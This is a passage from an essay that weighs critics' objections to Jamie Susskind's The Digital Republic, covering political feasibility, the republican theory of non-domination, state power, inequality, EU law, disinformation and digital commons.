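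Susskind could reply that a single set of rules would be worse. He told Democracy Paradox that the book offers a "menu", because social media, robotics and artificial intelligence may all need different laws. The Irish Times agreed that treating digital technology as one sector is a mistake. Leslie also called the book a blueprint, although Susskind says in it that it isn't one, as Andrew Kelly pointed out in the Bristol Ideas interview. Leslie is only partly to blame for this, since the Goodreads blurb calls the book "a groundbreaking blueprint".

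Policymakers choosing among Susskind's proposals still need some guidance on which matter most. A minister with time for one bill would want to know whether inspectors matter more than tribunals, and which reforms are useless without the others. Leslie's criticism holds to that extent, even if Susskind never promised a complete plan.

### Is Susskind too optimistic about politics?

Huminski admired the book's philosophy but called politics its "elephant in the room". He thought that American policymaking rewarded inaction, that Congress was slow and bitterly divided, and that lobbyists worked to keep regulation light. Republicans and Democrats both disliked the present situation, but the left complained about monopolies and misinformation, while the right complained about hidden limits on users' posts and about Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. Huminski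 found Susskind's plan to change the industry's incentives "a touch too optimistic". Kirkus also doubted that those who control the internet would give up power unless forced to.

Huminski exaggerates a little when he says that Susskind avoids politics. Khoo notes that the book deals with corporate lobbying, and Wineberg reports that Susskind blames weak enforcement in America on each party's fear of what the other would do with stronger regulators. Wineberg thought repeated budget cuts were the real cause, but Susskind had at least considered why governments fail to act.

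Susskind admits the difficulties in interviews. He told Bristol Ideas that companies often outmatch regulators in and out of court and that public bodies struggle to keep good scientists. He told Democracy Paradox that politicians lack the will and understanding to act, and that industry can capture the process and produce bad laws. His remedies include government staff whose job is to anticipate problems, so that the state can prevent harm instead of responding to it afterward. He says much less about how to make a government want to adopt such measures.

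Susskind writes in The Digital Republic that the difficulties of good governance are no argument for doing nothing: "They're an argument for doing better" (quoted in The Irish Times). This is a good answer to anyone who wants to leave the industry alone, but not to Huminski or Cohen, who both want governments to act and doubt that they will act in the way Susskind describes. He told Digital Trends that power should move from technology companies to parliament and from parliament back to the people, but legislators would have to vote against their own interest to make the second transfer.

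Susskind doesn't mention Cohen, Arthur, Leslie or Huminski in any of these interviews, and no reply to a named reviewer has turned up elsewhere. His answers are general, so it would be unfair to treat them as his best defence against each critic.

Cohen thought the proposed checklists and penalties for moderators had "Orwellian overtones" and would be politically a nonstarter in America. He cited the Department of Homeland Security's advisory board on disinformation, which had collapsed in controversy that spring. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that he would never want the state involved in decisions about particular posts or people, and spoke of placing professional duties on senior people in the industry. Fining an executive for having no appeals process is less alarming than fining a moderator for leaving a post up, but Americans who distrust the government may not trust it to respect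 the difference. The law has also since become a bigger obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects platforms when they select and arrange what users see.

Huminski's pessimism has proved more accurate about Washington than about Brussels. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. Its AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, provides for checks on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before they go on sale. The European Commission had proposed both laws before Susskind's book came out. The AI Act also lets many developers do the checking themselves, whereas Susskind wants a public body involved. The United States has no general federal equivalent of either law, although the Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical software and New York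 City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. John Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, wrote in September that AI companies faced very few meaningful limits from governments. That is too sweeping for Europe but a reasonable description of Washington. Bills were pending in Congress and the states.

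## Does the republican theory behind the proposals hold up?

Some reviewers who doubted Susskind's proposals, such as Huminski, still liked the philosophy behind them. John Naughton, in The Observer, thought it set the book apart. He argued that most critics of technology companies accept the companies' power as legitimate and complain only about how they use it, whereas a republican objects to the power itself, whoever holds it. New Books Network makes a similar point in its summary of the podcast interview *Jamie Susskind, "The Digital Republic"*, writing that the industry's problems are not the fault of "a few bad apples at the top".

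Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, four months after the book came out in Britain, shows why this matters, because users who had been content with the old management had no protection when the owner changed. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, a Dutch doctoral dissertation, recounts how Musk restored banned accounts, briefly banned some journalists, and then asked users whether he should step down as head of the company, promising to abide by the result. More than 17 million people voted, 57.5% of them for him to go, and he appointed a new chief executive the following year. But he still owned the company and had held the vote only because he chose to, so a republican would say that winning it made Twitter's users no freer.

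Naughton quibbled that "market individualism" is just neoliberalism under a milder name. Susskind's description supports the point. He told Bristol Ideas that market individualists think that society works best when people pursue their own interests, that the state should do little beyond protecting property and contracts, and that countries should compete to cut regulation and tax.

David Anderson's review gives some reason to call Susskind's target something other than "neoliberalism." Anderson begins with John Perry Barlow, the Grateful Dead lyricist who told national governments in 1996 that they had no sovereignty over the internet. Anderson thinks American law has fused this kind of free-speech absolutism with laissez-faire capitalism. Many people share Barlow's dislike of censorship without wanting lower taxes, so "neoliberalism" would describe only half of what Susskind is attacking.

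Anderson also says that Susskind understands the appeal of market individualism, which is considerable, since the internet grew up under it. Susskind admits that users get "awesome stuff" such as Google for free, in exchange for data that is worth little to any one of them. He thinks paying people for their data would miss the point, because their loss is political. He therefore has to explain what is wrong with this exchange even when users are happy with it.

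### Is a Facebook user like a wife in an Ibsen play?

Republicans usually explain this with a story about a kind master. Philip Pettit's version, which Prospect's *Just Freedom* retells, is about Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband doesn't interfere with her choices, but he could, so she isn't free.

The obvious objection is that Nora could hardly leave her husband in the 1870s, while a Facebook user can close an account in a few minutes. Susskind could answer that owners can make leaving harder, as Musk did when Twitter blocked links to Mastodon, a rival network. He could add that people who leave still live in a society whose politics the platform affects. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that if social media were eroding democracy, an individual might have no measurable loss to sue over.

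The second answer is better, but it changes the argument. Someone who has never used X isn't under Musk's power in the way that Nora is under her husband's. That person may have lost an equal say in politics, which is a complaint about democracy more than about personal freedom.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that republicans traditionally cared about the free person, the Roman *liber*, more than about the free choice. This focus helps Susskind with the consent trap, because someone can click "I agree" freely and still be dependent. But it also requires him to show that a company's power lowers people's standing in general. An algorithm that decides whether they get a job or a mortgage might do that, but an annoying news feed probably doesn't.

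Susskind's examples also point to two different remedies, either abolishing a position of power or limiting it. In his interview with Democracy Paradox, he said that republicans had wanted to abolish kingship and slavery, rather than to have nicer kings and kinder slave owners. He also said that they wanted rights for workers and an end to the laws that gave husbands power over wives, and those reforms left employment and marriage in place. When he says that the problem is "the idea of a Zuckerberg", he seems to want to abolish the position, but most of his proposals would keep it and attach duties to it.

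I think the milder reading is the one that makes sense of the book.

The law already gives parents, doctors and bankers duties that don't depend on any contract. A doctor has a great deal of power over a patient, but the patient can sue and a regulator can end the doctor's career. Power constrained by rules like these isn't domination, so a republican can accept private technology companies. But this holds only if the rules work, and the theory doesn't show that they will.

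### Freedom to experiment

Michael Neblo and Avery White of Ohio State University reviewed the book in Science in July 2022, together with *Dignity in a Digital Age* by Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley. They complained that Susskind sometimes neglected people's power to experiment with different ways of living, a criticism the publisher's excerpt left out. They cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that virtual things are no less real for being digital. If he is right, virtual spaces are new places to live a good life. They made this point mainly about Khanna, who treats "place" as physical, but they extended the general worry to Susskind.

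People can have either protection from power or the capacity to act without having the other. Suppose some housebound people build a town together in a virtual world. A law could stop the company that owns the world from deleting the town without notice, and could give the residents a right of appeal, but those protections wouldn't give them the tools to build a town in the first place. Another company might offer excellent tools but keep the right to delete whatever its users build at any time.

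*Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025), an article that applies republican theory to social media but doesn't discuss Susskind, explains that Pettit wants institutions that empower people as well as ones that protect them and restrain the powerful. He thinks the state should promote people's basic capabilities so that they don't depend on anyone else's goodwill.

Neblo and White's objection is therefore a better criticism of Susskind's emphasis than of republicanism. The ways of holding power accountable that he listed for Bristol Ideas included transparency, appeals, professional duties and breaking companies up, which mostly restrain the powerful. Mini-publics would give citizens something to do, but advising on policy is a rather narrow kind of experiment.

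He does care about experiments, however. He opposed a general ban on anonymity, partly because anonymity helps whistleblowers and people resisting power. The compliance costs that worried Leslie are a greater danger to experiments, because much of the experimenting happens on small, odd platforms.

### How much power should the state have?

Su-ming Khoo's 2023 review in *Policy and Practice: A Development Education Review* is the most hostile to the theory. Khoo begins by calling Susskind "oddly ambivalent about state and public intervention", given that he opposes market individualism.

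The ambivalence is deliberate, as one of the book's four principles, which Susskind calls parsimony, is that the state should get no more power than it needs. He told Bristol Ideas that the last thing he wanted was to move unaccountable power from corporations to governments. Neblo and White noticed this principle but treated it as a caveat in a book that presents private industry as the main threat and the state as the remedy.

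Pettit distinguishes domination by the state from domination by other people. Republicans have good reason to worry about both, and the two can work together. *Flood the Zone with Shit* gives the example of Twitter agreeing to restrict some posts in Turkey before the 2023 election at the request of the president, who was a candidate.

Parsimony doesn't determine how much power is enough, though. Susskind wants new regulators that can investigate companies, test products and refuse licences, and each of those powers looks necessary on its own. But a government that chose the regulators could use them to pressure platforms, even if it never ruled on a single post. Susskind's theory implies that regulators therefore need the same openness and rights of appeal that he demands of companies. Parsimony is a useful warning, but whoever drafts the law must still decide how much power to give regulators.

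Khoo's argument is stronger if she means public provision. The state Susskind described to Bristol Ideas sets rules and anticipates problems. He didn't suggest that it should run or fund an alternative to the commercial platforms.

### Wealth, race and empire

Khoo also objects that Pettit's idea of non-domination is too abstract. She disputes Susskind's distinction between Zuckerberg and the position he holds, arguing that inequality is now so extreme that a few individuals embody the power structure. She cites Oxfam's estimate that 26 people owned as much as the poorer half of humanity.

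Her evidence that money buys political control is weaker. She writes that Cambridge Analytica's tools secured Brexit, elected Trump and manipulated around 200 other elections. The company boasted of working on that many elections, but that doesn't show that it swung them. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company had not been involved in the Brexit campaign beyond some initial enquiries.

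Pettit does address poverty. *Flood the Zone with Shit* quotes him as writing that the aim is "to get rid of dependency, not just destitution". A poor person who must accept whatever terms a lender or employer offers is more exposed to domination than a rich one, so a consistent republican has to care about wealth.

Susskind recognises part of this problem. He told Democracy Paradox about a Facebook patent for judging people's creditworthiness by that of their friends. Such a system would penalise people for knowing others who struggle to pay their debts, and he pointed out that laws against discrimination by race, sex or age weren't designed for it. But a right to challenge the lender's algorithm wouldn't make the borrower or the friends any richer, and his remedies deal more with how companies treat poor people than with why they are poor.

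Khoo criticises Susskind for citing Adam Ferguson, the Scottish Enlightenment philosopher, with approval. She argues that elites have often used republicanism as a façade, and that Ferguson's version helped imperial powers make sense of ruling their colonies. Republicans did often claim freedom for themselves while denying it to others, as slaveholders did in Rome and America. This history is a good reason to distrust republicans who are vague about who counts as a citizen. But it doesn't refute the republican principle, by which the slaveholders were also wrong. Susskind includes conquerors and slave owners among his examples of people who dominate others.

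She also says that oppressed people don't invoke Pettit's kind of republicanism. That may be true of his academic theory, but oppressed people have often used the older ideas he revived. Mary Wollstonecraft used these ideas to attack women's dependence on their husbands, and the Knights of Labor, an American labour organisation of the 1880s, used them against employers.

The history is more relevant to Susskind's decision to limit his arguments to democracies with the rule of law. People in other countries are also subject to the power of American technology companies, often with less protection, and a theory that opposes domination in general should have something to offer them.

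Race raises a different problem, because prejudice can do harm without anyone directing it. Khoo recommends Safiya Noble's book on racism in search engines, and Susskind gave Democracy Paradox a similar example. Google once suggested antisemitic endings when someone typed "Why do Jews". He said its engineers weren't antisemitic and that the system was repeating other people's searches.

A republican can object that Google alone decided whether to leave those suggestions up. But Google didn't create the prejudice, and holding the company accountable wouldn't remove it. Cohen's review, which the Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted, quotes Susskind's definition of republicans as people who "oppose social structures" that let one group dominate another. Susskind does mention structures, but he is mainly interested in the powerful group at the top of them. Hoeksema goes further and argues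 that property rules, business models and users' habits all help sustain the platforms' domination.

### European law and disinformation

Khoo thinks Susskind's politics rest on preferring European norms to American commercialism and Chinese authoritarianism. She calls the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, "a behemoth that can hardly be implemented" and says it is grossly inadequate against disinformation.

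The first part is an exaggeration. A month after her review appeared, Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the GDPR for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Enforcement has often been slow, but that is a reason to improve it, as Susskind would say. He also has his own objections to European law, since the GDPR often lets companies rely on the kind of consent he calls a trap.

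Disinformation is a harder case for a theory about powerful people, because a false rumour may come from thousands of people with no one in charge. It is odd to blame the GDPR, which is about personal data, for failing to stop lies, but Khoo's broader point is that technology companies are only one part of the problem, alongside distrust of government, bad journalism and people who profit from conflict.

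*Flood the Zone with Shit* argues that disinformation is a form of domination anyway, because algorithms manipulate what people see and so prevent them from choosing with a proper understanding of their options. One of its examples is the disinformation that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024. A post blamed a migrant, although the killer was born in Britain. It had more than two million views within hours, and riots followed.

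The argument works for the algorithm that spread the post, since the companies control it and users don't, but less well for the people who shared the rumour, many of whom presumably believed it and had no particular power over anyone. Susskind's requirement that platforms have adequate systems would deal with the spread, but Khoo is right that it would do little about why so many people were ready to believe the story.

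### Regulating the platforms or replacing them

Khoo would rather see more digital commons, which are shared resources that communities build and run. She traces them to the civic networks of the 1980s, which united in 1990 as the Association for Progressive Communications, and counts today's open science and open education projects among them. She thinks these commons have done more for digital freedom in practice than American republican ideals have.

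But republicans can also support the commons. Hoeksema makes a republican case for cooperative and public platforms, with Wikipedia as one model, and criticises the EU's digital strategy for relying too much on markets. If the problem is that one person owns the place where people talk, shared ownership addresses it more directly than inspecting the owner's conduct.

Hoeksema also expects more of users, wanting citizens to support such platforms even when they cost money or are less convenient, whereas Susskind relies on the law. Susskind's approach is probably more realistic, since most people have stayed on the big commercial networks, where their friends are. Laws can protect them now, whereas a commons would help them only if they joined it.

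Shared ownership doesn't guarantee accountability either. The volunteer who runs a Mastodon server can usually ban a member without answering to anyone. English Wikipedia does better because its editors elect their administrators and can appeal blocks, the sort of safeguards Susskind wants for everyone else.
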